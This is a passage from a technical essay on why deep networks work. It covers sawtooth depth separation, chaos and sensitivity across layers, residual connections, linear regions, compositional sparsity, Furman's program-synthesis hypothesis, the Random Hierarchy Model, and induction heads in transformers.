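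The sawtooth is also extraordinarily steep. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, separated three layers from two using much gentler functions of many inputs. Such a result would be very hard to obtain for deeper networks, according to *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021). That paper calls a function "benign" if a computer can calculate it efficiently and its steepness grows only moderately with the number of inputs. If someone proved that networks of moderate size and some fixed depth of six or more can't approximate a certain benign function, they would also settle an open problem about threshold circuits, whose gates switch on when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough. To do that, they would have to overcome an obstacle that blocks most known proof techniques. So we don't know whether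 great depth is necessary for the kind of functions people usually care about.

*Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) conjectures that chaotic behaviour is the main reason shallow networks fail on the functions in these theorems. The tent map is a standard example of chaos, because applying it repeatedly magnifies small differences.

### How errors grow along a chain

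Take the inputs 0.1 and 0.101. The difference of 0.001 doubles at each link for as long as both values lie on the same side of the bend. After nine links the values are 0.8 and 0.288, which are 0.512 apart. They are now on opposite sides of the bend, and the tenth link turns them into 0.4 and 0.576. Ten doublings turn 0.001 into 1.024, slightly more than the width of the whole interval. Someone who knows the input only to within 0.001 either way therefore can't exclude any output between 0 and 1. Yet no single link does anything more dramatic than doubling a difference. (Errors in describing an early link can grow in the same way.)

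The general measure of this is the Lipschitz constant. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if K is the smallest number for which |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K·|x − y| holds for all x and y. For a chain,

K ≤ K_L · … · K₂ · K₁.

The product of the links' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the chain's constant. The tent map reaches this bound, so ten links with constant 2 give a chain with constant 1,024. Other chains can fall below it. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Both layers have constant 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

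For small differences, the Jacobian gives a more exact answer. It is the table of a layer's slopes, with one entry for the effect of each input on each output. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole network is the matrix product J_L · … · J₁, where each J_i depends on the values arriving at layer i. Unlike a Lipschitz constant, a Jacobian includes direction, so in the two-layer example the product correctly shows that nothing happens.

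In real transformers, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be too loose to be useful, even when the bound for every layer is valid. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes training transformers while holding down an upper bound of this kind. With the bound kept below 10, a model with 145 million parameters reached 21% accuracy on internet text. To match the 39.4% of NanoGPT, a standard small language model, the researchers had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. The largest number that fits into the usual 32-bit format is about 10³⁸, so a working network can't be stretching differences by anything like that much.

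### Order and chaos in random networks

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, calculated how much stretching is typical in a wide network with random weights. They drew each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of units in the layer before, and each bias from one with variance σ_b². In very wide layers the randomness averages out, and a single number describes what one layer does to a small difference between two inputs:

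χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√q* · z)²]

Here φ′ is the slope of the units' nonlinear function, z is a standard normal variable, E is the average over z, and q* is the mean squared signal arriving at a unit once it has settled to a constant level. Each unit adds up N small differences from the layer before, each multiplied by a random weight, and the expected square of the sum is σ_w² times the average squared difference in that layer. The nonlinear function then multiplies this square by its slope squared. So χ is the average factor by which the *squared* size of a small difference is multiplied in one layer, and over L layers the factor is χ^L.

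If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and any two inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers, until they are indistinguishable. If χ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, and nearby inputs drift apart. With tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1, the drift stops when the inputs reach a fixed, lower degree of similarity, typically after about 20 layers. Poole and colleagues sent a circle of inputs through networks of both kinds. In the ordered phase the circle contracted around a point, and in the chaotic phase it became a tangle whose total curvature grew exponentially with depth but not with width. They also proved that shallow networks can't efficiently compute the functions that typical chaotic networks compute, so this advantage of depth extends beyond hand-picked examples such as the sawtooth.

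Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) connected the two phases to training in *Deep Information Propagation*. As the gradient (the signal that tells training how to change each weight) passes backward through the network, its squared size is also multiplied by χ at each layer, so it vanishes in the ordered phase and explodes in the chaotic one. In the ordered phase, the similarity between two inputs approaches its final value, and the remaining gap shrinks as e^(−ℓ/ξ), where ℓ is the layer and ξ = −1/ln χ. If χ is 0.9, ξ is about 9.5 layers, and if χ is 0.99, it is about 100. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of many depths on handwritten digits and small photographs, and found them trainable only when the depth was not much greater than ξ. A very deep network of this kind therefore has to start close to χ = 1, which they call the edge of chaos. Even a little dropout (randomly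 switching off units during training) removes the sharp boundary between the phases and limits the trainable depth.

In a ReLU network, the slope is 1 for half of the arriving signals and 0 for the other half, so χ = σ_w²/2. If σ_w² is 2.5, χ is 1.25, and over 50 layers the squared size of a difference grows by a factor of 1.25⁵⁰, or about 70,000, which means the difference itself grows about 265 times. If σ_w² is 1.6, χ is 0.8, and the difference shrinks to about 1/265 of its original size. In a single layer, the difference grows by about 12% in the first network and shrinks by about 11% in the second, so looking at one layer would not suggest an explosion or a collapse. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) used the same kind of product to derive the value in between, σ_w² = 2, now a common starting point for training ReLU networks.

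In the ReLU example, if there are no biases, the whole signal grows by the same factor as the small difference, so the difference doesn't grow relative to the signal. *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018) therefore sets the weight variance to the value that keeps the signal's length constant, which is lower when units are noisy. Even then, the signals from two quite different inputs gradually become more alike. As *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks* (2019) explains, a ReLU raises the average of the signals passing through it and reduces their spread, so what the inputs have in common comes to outweigh what distinguishes them. At χ = 1.25, then, the ReLU network's signal explodes in scale, but the network isn't chaotic in the sense of Poole and colleagues, where nearby inputs end up pointing in different directions.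 That kind of chaos needs a function such as tanh.

A researcher can calculate χ from one layer's statistics and find the phase by multiplying χ across layers, even though neither phase is visible in a single layer. For wide random networks, this theory comes close to a composable explanation of how sensitive the whole network is. It works because each layer is an independent draw from the same distribution, so no layer has adapted to its neighbours, as layers do in end-to-end training.

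### What residual connections change

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the Jacobian of a layer is I + G_i. Here I stands for the unchanged copy of the stream and G_i for the layer's own contribution. With single numbers in place of matrices, three layers give

(1 + g₁)(1 + g₂)(1 + g₃) = 1 + g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₁g₂ + g₁g₃ + g₂g₃ + g₁g₂g₃.

Each term corresponds to a route that passes through some of the layers and skips the others. If 50 layers contribute 0.02 each, the product is about 2.7. The direct route contributes 1, routes through a single layer contribute 1, and routes through several contribute about 0.7. Such a network is easier to explain part by part because most of what a layer does reaches the output without passing through another layer. Without the direct route, 50 factors of 0.02 would reduce the signal to about 10⁻⁸⁵. With the direct route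 but a contribution of 0.25 per layer, the product is 1.25⁵⁰ again. Residual connections keep a signal from dying out, but they limit its growth only if each layer's contribution is small compared with the stream.

Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, showed that adding residual connections to random networks changes exponential growth or decay into something slower, in many cases a power of the depth. Growth can follow a power when the stream gets larger as layers add to it, so that each new contribution is smaller relative to the total. For example, if layer ℓ adds 1/ℓ of what is already there, it multiplies the total by 1 + 1/ℓ, and the product of these factors over 50 layers is 51.

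Transformers also contain layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before it enters each part. *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026) reports that when layer normalisation was removed from a 12-layer version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, all training runs diverged, whereas all five runs with it succeeded. The cause seems to have been attention, whose sensitivity to changes in the stream grew with the square of the stream's size. Rescaling only the inputs used to compute the attention weights made this sensitivity grow in proportion to the stream's size instead, and again all five runs succeeded. Excessive growth of the stream itself was not the main problem. A property of attention, combined with the way the parts are chained, accounts for the failure of the whole network.

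### Trained networks are not sawtooths

Any ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions and computes a single linear function within each one. The straight pieces of the tent map are linear regions in one dimension. In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) showed that the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. They left open how many weight settings come near the maximum number of regions.

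In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) found that networks with typical parameter settings have far fewer linear regions than the maximum possible. They proved that in a randomly initialised network, the average number of regions along a line segment through the input space is proportional to the number of units, regardless of how those units are divided into layers. A unit creates a boundary wherever its incoming signal crosses the threshold at which the unit switches on. If the signal isn't steep, it crosses the threshold only a few times, so each unit adds only a few regions.

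The condition on steepness makes this consistent with the results about chaos. A graph that stays between 0 and 1 can have 1,024 full-height pieces only if its average steepness is 1,024. The sawtooth is that steep. Chaotic networks also become steeper with every layer, but a network that starts near χ = 1 doesn't.

Hanin and Rolnick then trained ReLU networks on handwritten digits to between 95% and 98% accuracy. The number of regions along a line began very close to the number of units, fell slightly early in training, rose again, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network, most of the teeth disappeared. The weights that produce a sawtooth have to match one another closely, and ordinary training doesn't seem to push a network towards them.

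In their second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) studied the possible patterns of active and inactive units. They showed that the average number of patterns at initialisation is bounded by the number of units raised to the power of the input dimension. The bound does not depend on depth. Experiments agreed with this even when the networks had to memorise data, a task that should produce as many patterns as possible.

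A network with few regions along a line may still have many in the whole space. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), the bound on the expected number of regions is of the order of 2^N when the number of units N doesn't exceed the number of inputs. One of the digit networks had 192 units and 784 inputs, so the bound allows up to about 2^192 regions in the whole space, even though a line meets only about 192. The results therefore mean that a trained network is simple along most paths, but they don't imply that anyone could list its regions. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites similar findings from two other studies. One found relatively simple regions near the data, and the other found that regions became less dense during reinforcement learning.

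This is mildly encouraging for explanation, because training doesn't usually produce the hardest cases that composition allows. But these results all concern plain ReLU networks, most of them small, and attention isn't piecewise linear.

### Sensitivity in trained transformers

In transformers, researchers measure how a small change to the stream grows or shrinks from layer to layer. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test on the sentence "Cats are animals" that changed one number in the stream by 0.01 or by 1% at several depths. Early layers tended to damp the change and later layers to amplify it. One sentence is very little evidence, and changing a single number may miss the directions to which a layer is most sensitive.

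How fast a change grows also depends on its size. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026), changes of size 0.1 grew at rates that depended on their direction, roughly as the Jacobian predicts. Changes of size 10⁻¹⁰ grew at similar rates in every direction and reached very large gains in the later layers. A change that small is below the rounding step of 32-bit arithmetic for numbers near 1, so at least part of what grew was probably rounding error. Large amplification at that scale may come more from how a computer carries out the calculation than from the function the network is supposed to compute.

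*Chaos in reason* (2026) reports signs of chaos in language models and divides the growth of a disturbance within a layer among attention, the MLP, normalisation and the residual connection. Strictly speaking, chaos is a property of processes that go on indefinitely. One pass through a transformer ends after a fixed number of layers, so measurements of it can show amplification over those layers but not long-run behaviour. When a model writes text, however, its output becomes part of its next input, so differences can keep growing over many passes.

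To learn whether sensitivity composes, we need to measure both the single layers and the whole stack in the same model. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, did this at successive stages of training in two Pythia models, small language models with public training checkpoints. Farid estimated the largest factor by which each layer, and the whole stack, stretches any small change. In the 12-layer model, the averages imply that a typical layer stretched its most sensitive direction about 2.4-fold before training and about 14-fold afterwards. Multiplied together, the layers' factors give about 30,000 before training and tens of trillions afterwards. But the whole stack's factor rose only from roughly 220 to roughly 1,000.

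The gap opens because the layers' sensitive directions don't line up. When one layer strongly magnifies a change, the change mostly reaches the next layer in a direction to which the next layer is less sensitive, as in the pair of layers that each double one number and halve the other. Farid measures alignment by dividing the logarithm of the whole stack's factor by the sum of the logarithms of the layers' factors, which gives 1 when the most stretched directions match perfectly. During training, this ratio fell from 0.52 to 0.22 in the 12-layer model and from 0.67 to 0.36 in the 6-layer one. The evidence is thin, with two models of at most 160 million parameters, eight prompts and contexts of 16 tokens, and nobody has yet shown that the pattern holds in large models. If it does, a list of how sensitive each layer is will become less informative about the whole network as training goes on,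 unless it also records which directions each layer stretches and where the previous layer sends its output.

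## Composition as an explanation of why deep networks learn

Telgarsky proved with the sawtooth that some functions need depth. But ordinary training doesn't produce sawtooths, so they can't explain why deep networks do well on photographs and text. Tomaso Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues think the explanation is that the functions people want networks to learn almost always consist of pieces that each take only a few inputs. Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, calls this property compositional sparsity.

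### Pieces that take few inputs

A function of d inputs is compositionally sparse if someone can break it into steps, with no loops, so that each step takes at most k values and k doesn't grow with d. With eight inputs and k = 2, one such function is

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈))).

The pieces form a binary tree, like the seven matches of a knockout tournament with eight players. Such a tree with d inputs has d − 1 pieces.

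To see how much this structure saves, let ε be the largest error we accept, and let m be the number of derivatives of the function that stay within fixed bounds, so that a larger m means a smoother function. We could approximate a function by cutting its input space into small cubes of side h and fitting a simple formula in each one. The error is then about h^m, so h has to be about ε^(1/m), and in d dimensions we need about ε^(−d/m) cubes. A shallow network, with one hidden layer, needs roughly that many units if all we know about the function is how smooth it is. A deep network whose layers match the tree can approximate each piece separately, and each piece has only two inputs:

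shallow: ε^(−d/m) units
deep: (d − 1) · ε^(−2/m) units

For d = 8, m = 1 and ε = 0.1, the shallow network needs about 10⁸ units and the deep one about 7 · 100 = 700. With 16 inputs, they need about 10¹⁶ and 1,500. The shallow network's exponential growth with the number of inputs is called the curse of dimensionality. The deep network avoids it because d is not in the exponent of its unit count.

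Both figures leave out constant factors, which can be large. In the tree, the error of each piece passes into the pieces above it. If changing one input of a piece never changes its output by more than the input changed, the seven errors add up to at most 7ε. To keep the total below 0.1, each piece must then be accurate to 0.1/7, which takes about 4,900 units per piece and 34,300 altogether. That is still only about 1/3,000 of 10⁸. Steeper pieces would magnify the errors, so the tree would need more units.

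The shallow figure is also a worst case. For example, the sum of eight numbers fits the tree, but a single hidden layer can compute it with one or two units. The deep figure does not account for training. Poggio notes that finding the sparse structure by training often takes a dense network with far more parameters than the final function needs.

Compositional sparsity isn't the only property that could overcome the curse of dimensionality. If the function in the example had eight bounded derivatives (m = 8), the shallow network would need only about ten units. The data might also occupy only a few dimensions, or the answer might depend on only a few weighted sums of the inputs. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) argues that these properties don't account for the success of depth. For real images, the function would need an unrealistic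 number of bounded derivatives, and simpler methods without depth can already exploit all three.

### A property that nearly everything has

Poggio goes further and claims that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. A function is efficiently computable if a computer can calculate it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the number of bits in the input and in the required precision. He argues that any such calculation can be laid out as a circuit with a reasonable number of logic gates, each with only a few inputs. A small piece of a neural network can imitate each gate, and joining these pieces gives a deep, sparsely connected network for the whole function.

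This sparsity is looser than that of the tree with seven smooth pieces. The circuit works on binary digits, which aren't smooth functions of a number. As a number rises from 0 to 1, its tenth binary digit switches 1,023 times. The circuit's depth can also grow with the length of the input. So the saving from 10⁸ to 700 doesn't apply to every function a computer can calculate.

If practically every function of interest is compositionally sparse, we can't use that property to predict which ones a network will learn. The comments on Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) give the example of pseudorandom functions, which cryptographers design to be quick to compute but impossible to tell apart from random ones in a feasible time. These functions are compositionally sparse, and a moderately sized network can compute them. But if training could learn one from examples in a feasible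 time, it would break the cryptography. The example also counts against Poggio's suggestion that training avoids the curse of dimensionality because the number of parameters isn't exponential.

One reply is that the property excludes far more functions than it includes. There are 2 to the power of about a billion possible functions of 30 yes-or-no inputs, and circuits of 1,000 two-input gates can compute at most about 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ of them. So the theory explains why networks can succeed without being able to represent every function, though it doesn't identify which of the remaining functions are learnable.

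Poggio's own answer is that each piece is easy to learn because it has few inputs, and that a network can learn the whole function if the data show what the separate pieces do. A gate with two binary inputs, for example, has only four cases to learn. Examples of a pseudorandom function give the first inputs and the final output, but none of the intermediate results. Text often includes intermediate results, as in a worked solution to a long sum, and a model that learns to predict the next word has to predict those too.

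A commenter on Furman's essay recalled an experiment that fits this answer. The task was to combine the answers to k simple image questions with exclusive-or, which gives 1 if an odd number of the answers are 1. Networks trained only on the final answer stopped learning at around k = 4, while networks also trained on the separate answers reached k = 20. The commenter gave these numbers from memory and couldn't find the paper again. If they are right, a compact compositional structure wasn't enough alone, and the networks also needed some information about the intermediate steps.

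### Furman's hypothesis

Zach Furman published the essay in January 2026. He hypothesizes that deep learning works because it performs a tractable form of program synthesis, by which he means a search for simple algorithms that are composed of parts and explain the data. The theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers all possible programs and gives more weight to shorter ones, but no computer can carry it out exactly. Furman says the idea isn't original to him and calls the essay a snapshot of a hypothesis, far from finished research.

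He uses "program" to mean a solution built by composing simple pieces that each act on few inputs, which is close to Poggio's definition. He compares the network to a programmable chip, in which an engineer configures a generic grid of logic components into a particular circuit. The architecture corresponds to the grid, and the trained weights correspond to the configuration.

Furman's direct evidence comes from two cases. In one, a small transformer learning to add numbers modulo 113 first memorised its training examples and much later switched to a trigonometric method that also worked on new ones (a delayed jump known as grokking). Both solutions fitted the training examples, so the examples alone can't have favoured the second. Furman thinks weight decay, a penalty on large weights, caused the switch in this case, but he isn't sure how far that explanation extends.

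The other case is InceptionV1, where Olah's group found the car circuit. In that circuit, window detectors take input from neurons that respond to rectangular shapes with reflective textures, and car-body detectors take input from neurons for smooth, curved surfaces. A dog-head detector takes input from neurons for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The network reuses parts across its thousand categories rather than building a separate set for each. For example, the edge detectors that help it recognise wheels also help it recognise faces and buildings. Furman stresses this reuse because it is what makes an algorithm more compact than a lookup table.

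I would separate the claim that a trained network contains compositional algorithms from the claim that training searches for simple ones, because the evidence for the two differs.

The vision circuits are good evidence for the first claim, at least for parts of one full-scale classifier. They provide little evidence about the second, because studying a trained network doesn't compare the solutions that training might have found.

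For the second claim, Furman relies mostly on indirect evidence. In a 2017 experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the same image classifier once with correct labels and once with random ones. It fitted both sets almost perfectly, but only the network trained on correct labels did well on new images. The architecture could evidently memorise, so something else must have led it to a solution that generalised when one existed. Furman attributes this to a bias towards simple programs, which exist for real labels but not for random ones. He also points out that networks with different architectures often learn similar internal representations. He acknowledges that researchers still disagree about why networks generalise.

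Furman acknowledges that clean, complete circuits are rare and that the known ones could be exceptions. He suspects that they are easy to read because of unusual constraints, such as the sparse connections of image networks. There is also no definition of the program that a given set of weights implements. Programs are discrete, but weights vary continuously, so if we gradually change a network with a subroutine into one without it, there is no obvious point at which the subroutine disappears. And nobody has explained how training could find good programs without an impossibly long search. Furman hopes that degeneracy is part of the answer, meaning that the weights can change in some directions without affecting the output. For example, a network with some permanently inactive neurons behaves like a smaller network.

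Furman's answer to the messiness of most networks is less convincing. He cites a study in which researchers applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor running video games and failed to understand it, even though it was executing programs. This does show that failing to find a program is weak evidence that there isn't one. But Furman also says we should expect polysemantic neurons from a program written in an unfamiliar code. If both tidy and untidy circuits fit the hypothesis, looking inside networks can hardly produce evidence against it.

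### Objections in the comments

A commenter with a doctorate in program synthesis at first saw little in the essay beyond the familiar idea that programs are elaborate curves. Furman replied that he was claiming the opposite, that deep learning looks like curve fitting but behaves like a search over programs. The commenter then wondered who would disagree. He or she expected trained networks to be about as modular as living things, with "a lot of crazy coupling and fragility" and with solutions that are fairly simple but not the simplest. This prediction is weaker than Furman's and less hopeful for explaining networks by composing their parts.

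Another commenter objected to the word "program", arguing that every setting of a network's weights is already a program and all of these programs have the same length, so the preference must be for simple functions. The commenter added that a lookup table and a trigonometric method generalise equally well if they give the same answers on all inputs. Furman answered that there is a level between the weights and the function, because the weights implement an effective program, which computes the function. Two networks can compute the same function and still respond differently to further training, because training acts on their actual weights.

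The same commenter doubted that a general preference for simplicity is enough, because architecture and adding altered copies of training images also affect how well networks generalise. Nobody in the discussion asked whether the programs in small networks resemble those in large ones, although one of Furman's two main cases is a small network.

### Learning a hierarchy of synonyms

To find out when networks learn a compositional structure, researchers need tasks whose structure they know. Cagnetta and colleagues designed one called the Random Hierarchy Model, which works like a grammar. Each class can be expressed by any of r different sequences of s high-level features, each high-level feature by any of r sequences of s lower-level ones, and so on through L levels. The lowest-level features form the input, which therefore has d = s^L positions. Alternative sequences for the same feature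 are called synonyms. The rules are random, except that no sequence can stand for two features. The training data include the inputs and their classes but not the features at the levels in between.

Take eight classes, eight possible features at each level, s = 2, L = 3 and r = 8. There are eight input positions and 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need about

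P* = n_c · r^L

training examples, where n_c is the number of classes. Here that is 8 · 8³ = 4,096, or about one in 4,000 of the possible inputs. They counted a task as learned when the error on new inputs fell below a tenth of the error from guessing.

Two-layer networks needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs, even though they only had to reduce their error to 70% of the error from guessing. However, this experiment varied the number of features in two-level hierarchies with four input positions. The claim that the requirement grows exponentially with input length is therefore an extrapolation. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) gives requirements of r^L for deep networks and r^(s^L) for shallow ones, and describes the separation between them as conjectured.

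The formula for P* follows from a counting argument. Synonyms occur equally often in each class, so a network can identify them by their frequencies if it has enough examples to tell real differences in frequency from chance. In the example with 4,096 inputs, a class can produce the pair of features at a given position in 8³ = 512 ways, and there are 64 possible pairs. Each pair therefore arises in about eight ways, and because the rules are random, this number typically varies by about √8, or 35%. This variation produces the real differences in frequency that the network has to detect. A training set of 4,096 contains 512 examples of each class, so each pair appears in a given position about eight times per class, and chance makes this number vary by about 35% as well. With fewer examples, chance would hide the real differences.

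To test this account, Cagnetta and colleagues changed the rules so that every pair of features was equally common in every class. The task kept its hierarchy and the networks had the right depth for it, but their answers were often close to guesswork even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. This is the clearest evidence that composition alone doesn't make a task learnable. Parts of the input must also carry some information about the answer. In exclusive-or they don't, because if even one input is unknown and random, the others give no information about the result.

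How a network trains also matters. In the lazy regime, where training hardly changes a network's internal features, deep networks suffered from the curse of dimensionality even when their layers matched the hierarchy.

Later work extends these results. *Provable Learning* uses composition as a method of proof. It first proves that training can learn a single layer, then chains these guarantees to cover a deep network. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) reports that a version of CLAPP, a method that doesn't send error signals back through the whole network, learned the hierarchy from about as many examples as standard training. End-to-end training may therefore not be necessary for such tasks, although this version relied on some extra non-local information.

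*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) compares the Random Hierarchy Model with theories that describe data only by averages and correlations between pairs of values. Those theories predict that networks learn large-scale patterns first. The Random Hierarchy Model predicts that networks learn local patterns first and then combine them into larger ones, and the thesis reports this order in practice. It also reports that when the class of a generated example changes, low-level features of the original remain in new combinations, as they do in natural data.

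The link between artificial grammars and ordinary images is still loose. For CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues guessed that r is between 5 and 15 and L is 3. The formula then gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But with L = 4 the range would be about 6,000 to 500,000, and nobody knows the right values of r and L for photographs.

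### From a class of tasks to one trained network

For the Random Hierarchy Model, the theory does describe part of what happens inside the network. Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's activations changed. Once the training set reached about P* examples, swaps at the lowest level had little effect on the second layer and those above it. Swaps one level higher had little effect from the third layer on, and the pattern continued at higher levels. These results show what information is discarded at each interface, and they match the hierarchy of the task. The researchers could make this measurement because they had written the rules and so knew which inputs were synonyms, but nobody has such a list for photographs or English text.

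Poggio also predicts that if the MLPs in trained transformers implement pieces with few inputs, it should be possible to remove most of their weights with little loss of accuracy, and the number of weights left per neuron shouldn't grow with the width of the network. He cites reports of language models that keep working after losing up to 99% of their weights in some settings. A pruned network would have simpler wiring, but it may not work in the same way as the original.

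The general theorem can't settle this. Any trained network is compositionally sparse in a trivial sense, because a computer runs it by adding and multiplying numbers two at a time, and a list of those operations would explain no more than a list of the weights.

Even the more specific theory of the Random Hierarchy Model applies to a task, not to an individual network. In the case above, two networks that start from different random weights should both need about 4,096 examples and learn to ignore synonyms, but they may use different neurons and weights to do so.

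## Mechanisms found in small transformers that recur in larger ones

If two networks with the same layout can solve a task with different neurons, a small transformer and a large one might have no mechanisms in common. The best-studied candidate for a shared mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads by studying transformers without MLPs, adding one attention layer at a time.

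### From one attention layer to two

A transformer with no attention layers predicts the next token from the current token alone, so it can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". A transformer with one attention layer can also use an earlier token. If "keep" came earlier and the current token is "in", the next token may well be "mind".

A head does this with two separate tables. One gives how strongly the current token attends to each possible earlier token, and the other gives how much an attended token raises the probability of each possible next token, regardless of the current token. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such mistakes, which are predictable from the two tables.

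In one single-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied tokens. They attended to an earlier token and raised the predicted probability that it would come next, but only where general statistics made that token plausible. They did not use what had come before the token when it appeared earlier.

A two-layer model can do better. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B and later A again. At the position of B, a previous-token head in the first layer attends to the token just before it and adds a record of that token to B's residual stream, which now represents both B and the token that preceded it. When A occurs again, an induction head in the second layer attends to the position whose record matches the current token. That position is B's, so the head copies B's identity into the current stream, which makes B the likely next token.

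The difference from a single layer lies in the score that determines how strongly position i attends to position j. If x_i is the encoding of the token at position i and W is a matrix of learned weights, then, leaving out information about position, the scores are

one layer: x_iᵀ W x_j
two layers: x_iᵀ W x_{j−1} + other terms.

The second formula compares the current token with the token *before* j. If W gives high scores to identical tokens, the head attends to the token that came after an earlier copy of the current token.

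Without information about position, a single attention layer can't predict the next token by finding what followed the current token earlier in the text. For example, the right continuation of "Ada Quill, Ben Stone, Ada" is "Quill", while that of "Ada Stone, Ben Quill, Ada" is "Stone". Both sequences contain the same tokens and end with the same one, so the layer computes the same weighted average for both and must make the same prediction.

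Real transformers have information about position, so a sufficiently large single layer could tell the two apart. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a lower bound on its size. One layer can solve the task for every sequence of n tokens only if the number of heads, multiplied by the number of dimensions and the bits of precision, grows at least in proportion to n. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and precision that grows with the logarithm of n, so doubling the length of the text adds only a fixed number of bits.

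In the proof, Alice has k bits and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. They form a sequence by putting one of Bob's symbols before each of Alice's bits. Bob uses a question mark for the bit he wants and zeros for the others, and the sequence ends with another question mark. At that last question mark, the induction task is to give the token that followed the earlier one, which is the bit Bob wants.

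In a single layer, each token's contribution to the weighted average depends only on that token, its position and the final question mark. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of her bits and send Bob just the totals, which take up h·m·p bits, up to a constant factor. Bob adds the contributions of his symbols and completes the calculation. Since he could have wanted any of the k bits, the message has to contain enough information for all of them, so h·m·p must be at least proportional to k. With two layers, Alice can no longer compute her totals alone, because the first layer can mix Bob's symbols into the streams of her bits.

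The theorem is weak at realistic sizes. A layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has h·m·p of about 147,000, so the bound doesn't rule out a single layer that handles a few hundred tokens. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) also points out that, under bounds like this, a given number of heads might still succeed with enough dimension or precision. Sanford and colleagues cite more direct evidence from an experiment in which researchers struggled to train one-layer transformers on the task but succeeded with two layers.

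The induction circuit is a clear example of a behaviour that arises from chaining layers but can still be explained by its parts. Neither head produces the behaviour alone, but it follows from a short description of each head and of what the second reads from the first. Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right positions. The connections between heads were simple in the two-layer model they examined most closely. Only one first-layer head had a substantial connection to second-layer heads, and most heads weren't involved in any composition.

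### Induction heads in models with up to 13 billion parameters

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for induction heads in 34 models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They suspected that these heads were responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text without any change to its weights. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

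In every model with more than one layer, this ability appeared abruptly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The advantage at the 500th token rose from less than 0.15 nats (a logarithmic unit) to about 0.4 nats, regardless of the model's size. At 0.4 nats, a model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times the probability. Induction heads formed during the same period. The models became better at completing names and phrases that had already appeared, and worse at some new ones. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, for example, they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

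Induction heads and the change that appears alongside them may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues considered the possibility that models learn at this stage to compose layers in general, and that induction heads are only one of several results. They also had just 15 snapshots of each large model's training, so the timing was less precise for those models.

Olsson and colleagues had stronger evidence for small models. They changed the architecture so that each head could blend the key of a token (the vector that other positions compare themselves with) with the key of the token before it. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The blended key supplies what a previous-token head normally provides, so in-context learning depended on access to the preceding token rather than on a second layer. They also removed individual heads from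 trained models. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning, but MLPs can interact with the heads, so it is harder to say how much of the ability the heads account for.

Olsson and colleagues did not run these ablations on their full-scale models. Their case that induction heads produce most in-context learning in those models rested on correlations and on the models' resemblance to small ones. All the measurements looked alike across sizes, and they questioned how a change of mechanism could have gone undetected. But they also gave a reason to expect such a change, since a large model has many more heads and can form kinds of composition that a small model is too small to form.

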